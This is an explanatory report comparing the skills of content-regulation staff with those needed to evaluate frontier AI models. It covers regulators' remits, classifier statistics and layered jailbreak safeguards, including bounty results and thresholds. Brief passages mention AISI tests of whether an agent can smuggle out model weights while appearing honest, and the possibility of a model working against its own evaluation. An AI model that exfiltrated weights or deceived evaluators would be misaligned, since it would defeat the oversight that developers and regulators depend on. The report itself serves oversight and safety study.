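# Trust-and-safety expertise and the skills needed to evaluate frontier AI risk

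## The two jobs and how to compare them

Trust and safety is the work of finding, judging and acting on harmful content and conduct on online services. It developed inside the companies that run social networks, search engines and games. *Scaling Trust on the Web* (Atlantic Council, 2023) described its practitioners as an insular community that was only then becoming a profession. Over roughly the past decade, governments have hired their own staff to check the companies' work. A content regulator is a public body that enforces online services' duties on illegal or harmful content. The examples used here are Ofcom in the United Kingdom, the eSafety Commissioner in Australia and the European Commission's team for the Digital Services Act (DSA).

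Evaluating frontier AI is a newer job. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Evaluators try to establish what such a model can do, focusing mostly on abilities that could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, or let the model escape human control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this work inside government since November 2023. The EU AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have overlapping tasks.

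People in both jobs talk about risk assessments, red-teaming and classifiers, and legislators have begun to give existing regulators responsibility for AI products. How well a career in content regulation prepares someone to evaluate frontier models therefore matters for staffing, and it varies considerably by task.

### Two working weeks

Content regulators spend a good part of their week reading. In 2025 Ofcom reviewed 104 risk assessments from online services, about two a week, totalling over 10,000 pages, according to Ofcom's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). In a risk assessment the company estimates how likely each kind of illegal content is on its own service, and the supervisor has to decide whether to believe the estimate. Ofcom told 11 platforms, including Snapchat, that it had serious concerns. Snapchat's second version still failed, in Ofcom's view, to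 reflect how likely illegal content was, and Snapchat agreed to redo the whole assessment only after Ofcom said it was considering enforcement. Other staff run investigations, in which they gather evidence, write a provisional decision, read the company's reply and write the final decision. Others look for services that ignore the rules. In August 2026 a supervision team finished a sweep of platforms hosting content harmful to minors, and in early September Ofcom fined the pornography provider Xgroovy £700,000 for weak age checks and another £30,000 for not answering a binding request for information, according to Mondaq's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026). Others draft the codes of practice that tell companies which measures will satisfy the law. Ofcom staff seldom rule on a single post, unlike staff at Australia's regulator, eSafety, which takes complaints from Australians about individual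 items.

Evaluators at the AI Security Institute (AISI) test AI models, often before their developers release them. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes this work. With the National Cyber Security Centre and other partners, the cyber team writes down how a serious attack might unfold and which abilities a model would need in order to help. It then runs automated tests, of which it had more than 80 when it wrote the agenda, graded in difficulty up to roughly the level of a professional. These tests are quick but often miss the most a model can do, so specialists in hacking and in AI also test the model by hand together, noting how little human help it needs to finish a task. Staff working on criminal misuse send the model a large set of reworded requests for help with crime and have a second model grade every answer. The autonomy team builds mock websites and networks to check whether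 an AI agent can smuggle a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of a system while appearing to do an honest job. AISI shares the results with the developer and officials, publishes some of them, and withholds the rest as too sensitive.

### The terms

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try hard to bring out its full ability. This effort, called elicitation, consists of giving the model tools, prompting it, fine-tuning it and making repeated attempts. If testers put little effort into elicitation, a poor score is weak evidence of what the model can do.

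A model may be capable of things it won't do for a stranger, because developers add safeguards. These are measures that stop or limit harmful use, such as refusal training, classifiers that screen requests, and account monitoring. Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as someone who wants it to fail, and testers often use it on the safeguards. Developers report the test results and their own judgement of the risk in a document called a system card.

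To judge what danger a test score implies, an evaluator needs a threat model, an account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and which step a model would make easier. The evaluator also needs some idea of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources available to them. If 20 of 100 novices finish a task with only the internet, and 35 of another 100 finish it with the internet and a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A model can score very well on a written test of dangerous knowledge and still give little uplift if a search engine would have helped the same people nearly as much.

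Precision and recall come from the content side, though evaluators of safeguards use them too. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. Recall is the share of harmful items that the system flags. In an invented example, a service has a million posts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier flags 1,500 posts, of which 900 are harmful. Precision is 900/1,500, or 60%, and recall is 900/1,000, or 90%. Both figures require ground truth, meaning the correct answer against which to check a judgement or a test result. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on knowing about the 100 harmful posts that the classifier missed.

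### Who does which job

The table gives the remits and powers of the six bodies that matter most for the comparison. Its entries are as of late 2026, except CAISI's, which describes the remit the US Commerce Department gave it in June 2025.

| Body | Job | Remit | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Content regulation | Enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 on services where users share content, search services and pornography sites | Can demand information, issue codes and fine up to 10% of global revenue |
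| eSafety Commissioner (Australia) | Content regulation | Enforces the Online Safety Act 2021, including industry codes and the minimum age for social media | Can order removal of material, demand reports and seek civil penalties |
| Commission DSA team (EU) | Content regulation | Supervises platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU | Can demand data, inspect premises and fine up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
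| AI Office (EU) | Frontier evaluation and enforcement | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Can evaluate models, demand information and corrective measures, and sanction |
| AISI (UK) | Frontier evaluation | Tests leading models before and after release and researches safeguards | None over developers; works by voluntary agreement |
| CAISI (US) | Frontier evaluation | Tests models for national security risks and helps write voluntary standards | None over developers; works by voluntary agreement |

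AISI was built to test models, which the content regulators were not, but it lacks their power to compel companies. It relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Events in autumn 2026 showed how fragile that arrangement can be. In September AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was over. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Accounts of the interruption differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) states that the Trump administration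 had blocked access for testers abroad, while The Indian Express, in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026), notes that ministers never confirmed any general loss of access. Later that month the government promised AISI another £120 million, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026), which can pay for staff and computing power but does not give AISI a right of access to models.

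Only the EU AI Office has formal powers both to evaluate models and to enforce rules on their providers. The European Commission's *European AI Office* (2026) lists among these powers evaluating general-purpose models, requesting information and corrective measures, and imposing sanctions. The AI Act allowed the Commission to fine providers of such models only from 2 August 2026, so the office has little record to judge yet.

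### Why AI models reach content regulators first

The earliest AI harms to provoke legislation resembled harms that content regulators already handled: fake nude pictures, images of child abuse, and chatbots that encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves. Children also took up the products quickly. In Ofcom's survey *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published that November, 81% of those aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. Lawmakers responded by using the laws they already had. Australia was early to do this, and since December 2024 an eSafety industry standard on illegal and other seriously harmful material has explicitly covered certain generative AI services.

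The British case shows what follows from stretching a content law over AI. The Online Safety Act covers three kinds of service. User-to-user services let people share content with one another, search services search more than one website or database, and the third kind publishes pornography. As Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains, a chatbot that fits one of these descriptions, or forms part of a service that does, falls under the Act. A chatbot escapes only if it meets three conditions together:

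- people can interact with the chatbot itself and with no other users;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers;
- it cannot generate pornographic content.

Chatbot output that a user posts on a social network counts as user-generated content, just as if a person had made it.

None of the three conditions depends on how capable the model is. A model that is outside the Act can come under it if its developer sells it with web search. This is also why Ofcom could investigate X over its Grok chatbot, which is built into a social network, but might not have been able to investigate a standalone product that did the same thing, as Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) points out. The gap is probably smaller in practice than it sounds. The UK government (2026) said in its response to the consultation *Growing up in the online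 world* that most of the chatbots children use most are already in scope.

Two Acts that received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 prepared for closing the gap but did not close it. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts a new section 216A into the Online Safety Act, which lets the Secretary of State amend that Act by regulations. The amendments must aim to reduce the risks to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences (listed serious crimes, including terrorism and child sexual abuse, that services must guard against most actively). An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, however little of its content is AI-generated. The regulations may give these services the same illegal-content duties as social networks and search engines, and may give Ofcom its usual powers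 to demand information from them and fine them.

The power has been in force since April. Ministers must report to Parliament on progress by 31 December 2026 unless they lay draft regulations first. In late November Ofcom still said that some chatbots were outside the regime and that the government was planning the new duties. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a law firm's commentary, correctly describes the provision as groundwork.

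The other statute, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, lets ministers require online services to restrict children's access to the whole service or particular features. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) notes that, except where children are concerned, the new powers cover only illegal conduct, so they leave dangerous but lawful chatbot answers largely untouched.

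Two details in the policing Act still lead a content regulator to an evaluator's questions. The first is the word "facilitation". Whether a chatbot's answer to a would-be terrorist facilitates an offence depends partly on whether the answer would work, and judging that requires some knowledge of capability and uplift. The second is a new offence of making, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images, which the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes as aimed at AI models optimised for the purpose. Because the illegal object is the model, an investigator has to show what someone trained or adapted it to do, and looking at images may not be enough to show that. While the Act was still a bill, the government explained that Ofcom would have a defence to the offence and that ministers could permit other organisations to hold such generators to test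 what they can do.

Ministers are using different legislation to address the risk of losing control of AI systems. In October, Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on serious AI incidents and near misses. A content regulator could end up responsible for the images a frontier model generates, while different officials handle any intrusions it makes into computer networks.

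### Five questions and three grades

Job titles are a poor basis for comparing the two kinds of work, since both contain dozens of tasks. The unit of comparison here is the single task, and the yardstick consists of five questions:

1. What does the person judge?
2. Where does the ground truth come from?
3. How soon does an error show?
4. How does the adversary behave?
5. What does one miss cost?

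This yardstick was developed for this report. No regulator or institute has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether it predicts how well staff later perform, so it is best treated as a way of organising evidence.

A moderator judges existing material, such as an image, a message or an account's history, while a capability evaluator judges what a system would do under conditions that may not have arisen yet. The ground truth for moderation is usually a written policy or statute, which a second reviewer, an appeal body or a court can apply to the same item. Some capability evaluations have an even firmer check, such as whether a piece of attack code gains access to a machine. Others have hardly any, for example when nobody is allowed to run the experiment that would settle whether a model's advice on a pathogen is sound.

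Errors in content work tend to surface quickly and in large numbers, because users complain when their posts disappear and victims complain when their reports lead to no action. If evaluators wrongly conclude that a model is harmless, the error can go unnoticed until another team elicits the model's capabilities better or somebody misuses it. Spammers and scammers try thousands of times, adapt to each obstacle and leave traces that an analyst can study, whereas a person who wants a weapon may need only one good answer and may have no earlier record. Evaluators also have to consider that the model itself could be working against the test, which is part of what AISI's autonomy team examines.

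Practitioners of content regulation know well that it involves tolerating some harm. The Atlantic Council's task force agreed that a democratic society has to accept some harm online to keep basic freedoms. A single missed image can do terrible damage to the person in it, but a social network is so large that some misses are certain, and regulators look at whether the company's system is good enough overall. That approach is much harder to defend where one miss might lead to thousands of deaths.

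Each skill gets one of three grades, depending on the answers. A skill carries over in full if staff could do the new task after a briefing. It carries over only in procedure if staff know the steps but need a specialist's judgement at some point. It does not carry over if the task needs different training.

The grade depends mostly on two of the questions, what the person judges and where the ground truth comes from. If both stay the same, a briefing is probably enough. If the steps are familiar but the right answer now comes from microbiology, the grade is procedure only. The remaining three questions help show how much a wrong grade matters. A manager who overrates the staff will find out and can fix it if errors show within days, but the mistake may go uncorrected for years on a task where errors are serious and show late.

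A test by the AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a fair first case for comparing the two jobs. AISI and its government partners wrote prompts asking for technical help with crime, some plainly harmful and some with innocent uses as well. One asked how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. AISI reworded and repeated the prompts to make a large set, put them to several models, and used a language model to grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. Anyone who has checked a moderation system would recognise the steps: write the categories, assemble a sample, label it, and count. A content regulator's fraud team could likely judge whether an answer about embezzlement was substantial, so for that subject the skill carries over in full. If the question were about a nerve agent, only the procedure would carry over. The team could run every step except judging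 the answers, because only a chemist can tell whether a route would work, yet the table of results would look the same. AISI lists limits to these runs that hold for either subject: they used only text, gave the model a single attempt, and measured willingness to comply, not whether the help would succeed.

### Doing the work and questioning those who do it

Saying that something "needs a specialist's judgement" doesn't specify what the non-specialist has to know. *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, a 2002 article by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes contributory from interactional expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, such as running the experiment, writing the exploit or training the model. Interactional expertise is enough command of the field's language to discuss the work with those who do it, follow their disagreements and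 ask questions they find worth answering, without being able to do the work oneself.

Collins was his own best example, having spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves without ever doing their physics. In an experiment that became public in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist wrote answers to the same technical questions, and judges from the field could not reliably tell which answers were the physicist's.

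Their article also draws on Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria after fallout from Chernobyl reached their hills in 1986. The farmers understood how their flocks grazed, which was directly relevant to the government's plans, but the government's scientists took little notice. In Collins and Evans's terms, the farmers had contributory expertise, but nobody on either side had enough interactional expertise to bring it into the discussion. Experienced trust-and-safety staff could be in a similar position at an AI institute. They know how abusers probe a system and come back after a ban, but machine-learning researchers may not know to ask them about it.

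A regulator's legal duties determine which of the two it needs. Under the Online Safety Act, the company makes the first judgement. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), a statement to Parliament, restates that providers assess the risks on their services and put proportionate measures in place, and that Ofcom sets out in codes what those measures can be. Checking such an assessment calls mainly for interactional expertise. Ofcom's staff did not need to be able to run Snapchat to tell the company that its estimates were not credible. If ministers use section 216A to extend the same duties to chatbots, much of the job would call for the same sort of expertise, but in a new subject. A body with the power to carry out evaluations itself, such as the AI Office, needs people who can do that work, whether as employees or contractors.

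A regulator that relies on interactional expertise faces two difficulties. The first is acquiring it. Collins and Evans say it comes from long immersion among practitioners, so a week of training will not supply it, and in frontier AI a large share of the practitioners work for the companies under supervision. A regulator who learns the language only from them may also pick up their assumptions. The second difficulty is checking the answers to the regulator's questions. When a platform understates the amount of illegal content on its service, victims, police and researchers can often produce contrary evidence. When a developer reports that its model gives no meaningful uplift towards a weapon, there may be no outside evidence until somebody with access to the model repeats the test. So a regulator can probably manage with interactional expertise in most of its staff, provided it can call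 on people with contributory expertise who are independent of the developer and can get access to the model.

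## Classifying content, and blocking dangerous answers

Classifying a piece of content means deciding which category of a written policy it falls into. Most moderation depends on this, whether the decision is made by a person or by a machine-learning model called a classifier. AI developers use much the same procedure to build classifiers that stop their models from answering questions about weapons and cyber attacks. Staff at a content regulator will have seen that procedure many times on the platforms they supervise.

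### Writing the rule and labelling a sample

Classifying content starts with a rule. Suppose a service bans "content that dehumanises people, or calls for violence against them, because of their religion" (the rule and the cases here are invented). Two sensible people will apply this rule differently, so the policy team writes guidance for reviewers, mostly borderline examples with an answer and a reason for each. A post that calls a religion's teachings absurd stays up because it attacks a belief, but a post that calls the followers vermin comes down. A newspaper article that quotes the vermin post stays up if it reports on or condemns the post. If somebody reposts the insult with a laughing emoji, the team may have no strong argument either way, but it has to choose so that reviewers decide such cases consistently.

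Reviewers then label a sample, and how the team draws it limits what they can learn. A random sample shows how common violations are but may contain very few. A sample of user-reported posts will contain many, but it cannot show how common violations are on the service. AI developers face the same choice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests built from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

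### Measuring agreement

Before training a classifier on the labels, the team checks whether reviewers agree. In this example, two reviewers have independently labelled the same 1,000 posts.

| | Reviewer B: violating | Reviewer B: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: violating | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Reviewer A: fine | 30 | 880 | 910 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 posts, or 94%. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the posts are plainly fine and even careless reviewers would agree on many of them. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

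κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept calling 9% of posts violating but picked them at random. Both would say "violating" on 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081 of the posts and "fine" on 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.8281, which makes 0.8362 in total. So:

κ = (0.94 − 0.8362) / (1 − 0.8362) = 0.1038 / 0.1638 ≈ 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. People often describe values between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial", but the raw counts are more useful to a manager. The two reviewers agreed on only half of the 120 posts that at least one of them called violating. The decision on a borderline post depends a good deal on which reviewer gets it.

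Kappa also varies with the mix of posts. If the reviewers had still split on 60 posts but agreed that 470 broke the rules and 470 didn't, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.88. A regulator therefore can't rank two platforms by their kappas without knowing how each sampled its posts.

A high kappa also doesn't prove that the labels are right, since two reviewers who follow the same mistaken guidance can agree perfectly. This matters less for hate speech, because the rule largely defines the right answer. The team reads the 60 disputed posts, works out which sentence of the guidance caused each dispute, and rewrites that sentence.

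### Setting the threshold and checking the errors

Companies can train a classifier on their own labelled posts, or buy one and use those posts to test it. For *Technology and Trust and Safety*, a report by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), Deloitte interviewed 26 trust-and-safety leaders. Five of the six large platforms (83%) preferred to build their own tools, while 58% of the small companies worked with outside providers. For known illegal images, companies can use a simpler method called hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list, but new material needs a classifier or a person.

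A classifier gives each item a score, and the team picks the threshold above which the service acts. In the previous section's example, the classifier flagged 1,500 of a million posts and caught 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. If the team lowers the threshold so that the classifier flags 4,000 posts and catches 960 harmful ones, recall rises from 90% to 96%, but precision falls from 60% to 24%. Reviewers then read about 42 more flagged posts for each additional harmful post they catch. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the posts are and how many reviewers the company has, and is a decision more for policy staff than for engineers.

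Once the classifier is running, the team samples its errors. False alarms are easy to find because reviewers read the flagged posts anyway. To find misses, somebody has to read posts the classifier passed. In the example, 40 harmful posts remain among 996,000 unflagged ones, or about one in 25,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none. Reviewers therefore concentrate on posts that scored just below the threshold and use user complaints to find the rest.

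More training examples fix some errors. Others occur because the rule didn't determine how to label the case, so the team has to revise the rule. Reviewers then have to relabel the old sample, because labels made under the previous rule are no longer ground truth.

### Screening questions and answers about weapons

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the most detail about using this procedure to guard a frontier model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a set of written rules listing kinds of content the model may discuss, such as high-school chemistry, and kinds it may not, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. The list of permitted content resembles the borderline examples in a moderator's guidance, and the researchers call it essential for limiting needless refusals.

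The labelling step is very different because a language model wrote the questions and answers for every category, and the researchers expanded the set by translating and rewording them. Each example gets its label from the category it was written for, so there is no agreement between reviewers to measure. This avoids having to collect thousands of real requests for help with a chemical weapon, but the quality of the labels depends entirely on the rules and on the model that wrote the examples.

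The 2025 system had one classifier for questions and one for answers. After every token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold.

Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of the system, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. But the prototype also refused too many harmless questions. Sharma and colleagues tested a later version on machine-written attacks, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% against the unguarded model. This version increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the increase in refusals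 was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week, 339 people tried and one found a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which works in two stages. While Claude writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The probe costs very little to run because the activations already exist, so Anthropic can apply it to every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the question and answer together, and the system combines the two:

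final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Two external classifiers shared more of their mistakes, and combining them helped less.

The researchers ran this system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score live traffic without blocking it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Moderation teams often work in a similar way, starting with an automatic screen that uses few resources, followed by a review that uses more. On a social network, a person often does the second review. A chatbot's user is waiting for an answer, so in this system another model does it, and people work on the rules beforehand and the errors afterwards.

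For an earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and the second so that the classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. A tolerance for false alarms therefore largely determined what the system blocked. An auditor of platforms would ask who chose 0.1% and on what grounds, and that question applies equally here.

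Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
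| Single classifier reading question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Earlier two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than the headline figure suggests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the older design in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas the paper counts refusals of all queries. The two figures are almost equal if nearly all traffic is harmless, but a content regulator would not accept one in place of the other from a platform.

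The evidence on robustness rests on very few discovered vulnerabilities. If the final system were exactly as weak as the older design, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time, assuming independent attempts. The final system is therefore probably stronger, but these counts alone don't establish it. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, using substantial effort and automated tools, though no bounty participant had found one that answered every question in full detail.

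OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes layered safeguards: trained refusals, classifiers that screen traffic, classifiers that read activations, and later detection of abuse. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned customers that the extra checks may sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

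Like moderation teams, developers revise their rules partly in response to complaints. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, switches to a less capable model when its safeguards flag a biology question. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut these switches by about 85% in the company's own testing, mostly on everyday health and educational questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeated the 85% figure in September and reported roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. It also quoted the founder of a routing company whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Fewer interventions are an improvement only if the classifiers still catch dangerous questions, which a count of interventions can't show.

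### When the harmful item is rare

A classifier's flags are worth much less when the harm is rare. Take a classifier with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%, meaning that it flags 0.5% of harmless items, and run it on a million items. Its precision depends on prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

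The first column below uses a prevalence of 1%, which might be realistic for a common kind of abuse on a social network. The second uses 1 in 100,000, which might be realistic for people seeking real help with a weapon. Both figures are illustrations, not estimates.

| Per million items | Prevalence of 1% | Prevalence of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 10,000 | 10 |
| Harmful items caught | 9,500 | 9.5 |
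| Harmful items missed | 500 | 0.5 |
| Harmless items flagged | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| Precision | about 66% | about 0.2% |
| Flags per harmful item caught | 1.5 | 527 |

The number of harmful items falls by a factor of a thousand, but the number of false alarms barely changes because there are about as many harmless items in both cases.

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag, finding one harmful item takes about three minutes at the higher prevalence and more than 17 hours at the lower one. At the lower prevalence, a biologist who needed ten minutes for each flag would spend 88 hours per harmful item. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless items in a row are also likely to start dismissing flags without reading them properly. Blocking every flagged item automatically would remove the need for review, but 5,000 users in every million would lose a legitimate answer. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers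 had an error rate of that order, and Cunningham and colleagues say it limited how far the company could deploy them.

A classifier with a precision of 0.2% can still be worth using. The one in the example raises about 526 false alarms for each harmful item it catches, so it is worth using if missing that item would do more than 526 times the damage of one false alarm. An insulting post would hardly ever do that much damage, but an answer that gave somebody the missing step towards a weapon easily could, even if most such people would fail for other reasons. Misses are also rarer, at one for every two million items instead of 500 per million, though each could do far more damage.

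Focusing scrutiny on accounts where harmful requests are more common can raise precision. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it has assessed as higher risk. If one request in 1,000 from such accounts were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 16%. This approach only helps with people who have already given some sign of their intentions.

Rarity also makes it hard to estimate misses by sampling, the usual method. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful. By a standard rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 10,000 are harmful, which is 300 per million. The example has only ten harmful items per million before any are flagged, so the sample is far too small to show how many the classifiers miss. Developers rely on red-teaming instead, which measures how well the classifiers stop the attacks that the testers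 happened to try. A moderation analyst who is used to sampling needs to know that a red-teaming result doesn't estimate how much harmful content the classifiers miss in real use.

### Who can say whether an answer is dangerous

Reviewers can learn to apply a written rule on hate speech fairly quickly, because the words and their context contain most of what they need. To judge an answer about laboratory work, they would need a scientist's help, as with the nerve agent request in the previous section, because wrong instructions can look as detailed and confident as correct ones. Two reviewers without scientific training could label a thousand such answers with high agreement (a kappa of 0.9) and both be wrong about which ones were dangerous.

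Automated grading does not remove the difficulty. In Anthropic's tests, a language model graded each answer against a model-written checklist of what a detailed answer should contain. An attack generally counted as successful if its answers earned at least half the points that an unguarded model's answers earned. This measures how much the attacker extracted, so it is a reasonable test of whether the safeguards held, but it doesn't show whether the extracted material would work. The grader also refused to grade about 1% of submissions in the public trial, and 10% on one question.

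According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, when SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the model, it produced the first answer to get full marks on both criteria of one difficult task. But when SecureBio's experts read the answer, they found possible problems with its efficiency and reliability. They left open whether it would be feasible in practice. OpenAI also consulted outside specialists, 14 for one biology test and 20 for two others, to help decide what score should cause concern. Specialists can be unsure too. In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for that model and the related Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that a threshold for help with novel weapons had not been crossed, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models.

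Specialists don't have to read every answer, however, because they can draw a line that other people can apply. Zvi Mowshowitz describes one for cybersecurity in *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on another Anthropic system card. The safeguards let users look for security flaws in source code, the readable form of a program. They block the same search in compiled binaries, the form computers run, because attackers do that more often, though some people have innocent reasons for it. Under the revised safeguards, classifiers interrupted 5% of one benchmark, down from 42%.

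A content moderator could learn to tell source code from a binary in an afternoon. But deciding to draw the line between them took someone who knows how attackers work, and noticing when attackers change their habits will take the same knowledge. This task therefore gets a mixed grade. Trust-and-safety skills carry over in full to running the procedure, which includes drafting guidance, sampling, calculating kappa and precision, and asking who chose the threshold. For weapons and serious cyber attacks, deciding where the line goes and whether a disputed answer crosses it also requires subject expertise, so only the procedural skills carry over.

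### What AI rules can borrow from social media rules

*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) makes the most direct argument that social media holds lessons for generative AI. Appel, a Stanford communication researcher, compares 21 features of the two technologies and finds that they share 12. For example, both moderate content and learn from data, and users can't see how either reaches its decisions. She concedes that the analogy is imperfect but argues that, for regulation, most of the differences are of degree, not kind. Her recommendations include countering political and other bias, giving outside researchers access, investing in trust-and-safety teams and hiring staff with local knowledge outside the United States.

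Appel's argument is convincing for the harms she has in mind. Complaints that a chatbot is politically biased closely resemble complaints that a platform is, and a regulator can investigate both by writing a rule, drawing a sample and labelling it. Her suggestion that AI companies adopt platforms' graduated penalties, including more guardrails for users who have misused a model before, also looks sound. OpenAI does much the same by treating higher-risk accounts more strictly.

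Her paper deals with content moderation and does not try to cover biological or cyber expertise, and some of its recommendations are less useful in those areas. She suggests asking the public what a good system would look like. People can reasonably say which insults a service should ban, or how many needless refusals they would tolerate for the sake of safety, but they can't judge whether a synthesis route works. Transparency is also harder. A platform can publish most of its hate speech policy without much danger, whereas Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their classifiers to keep the system secure. Outside researchers may still get access, but on terms more like a confidential inspection than a public data feed.

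Counting shared features also weights them equally. Two of the nine differences in Appel's table are that AI companies moderate content before anyone sees it and that users mostly can't tell when this happens. For a regulator, these could matter more than the 12 similarities together. Some of the people who see a harmful post on a social network will report it. Often the only person who sees a chatbot's dangerous answer is the one who asked for it, and that person has no reason to complain. Users whose legitimate requests are blocked do complain, and paying customers can leave. A company that relied on complaints to find its errors would therefore hear almost entirely about false alarms, and would tend to loosen its safeguards even when the dangerous answers they missed were the bigger problem.

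## Investigating abusive accounts and influence campaigns

A classifier judges one item at a time, which isn't enough when the harm depends on who is posting. Posts praising a mining deal can look the same whether they come from a thousand people acting independently or from one advertising agency running a thousand fake accounts. Investigators tell the difference by studying the accounts and the links between them. Social media companies have employed teams of these investigators for years, and the large AI developers now do too, because people who run fake accounts use chatbots to write their material.

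### From a first signal to a public report

An investigation begins with a signal, such as an automatic alert, an odd pattern or an outside tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has examples of each. The research project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about a Russian-speaking user who was producing material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. In another case, websites that looked like independent local newsrooms published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another.

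The investigators then look for other accounts in the same operation. These newsrooms belonged to a network of about 70 sites. Somebody had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted them all behind a single deployment. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts, most created in June and July 2025, commented on the articles.

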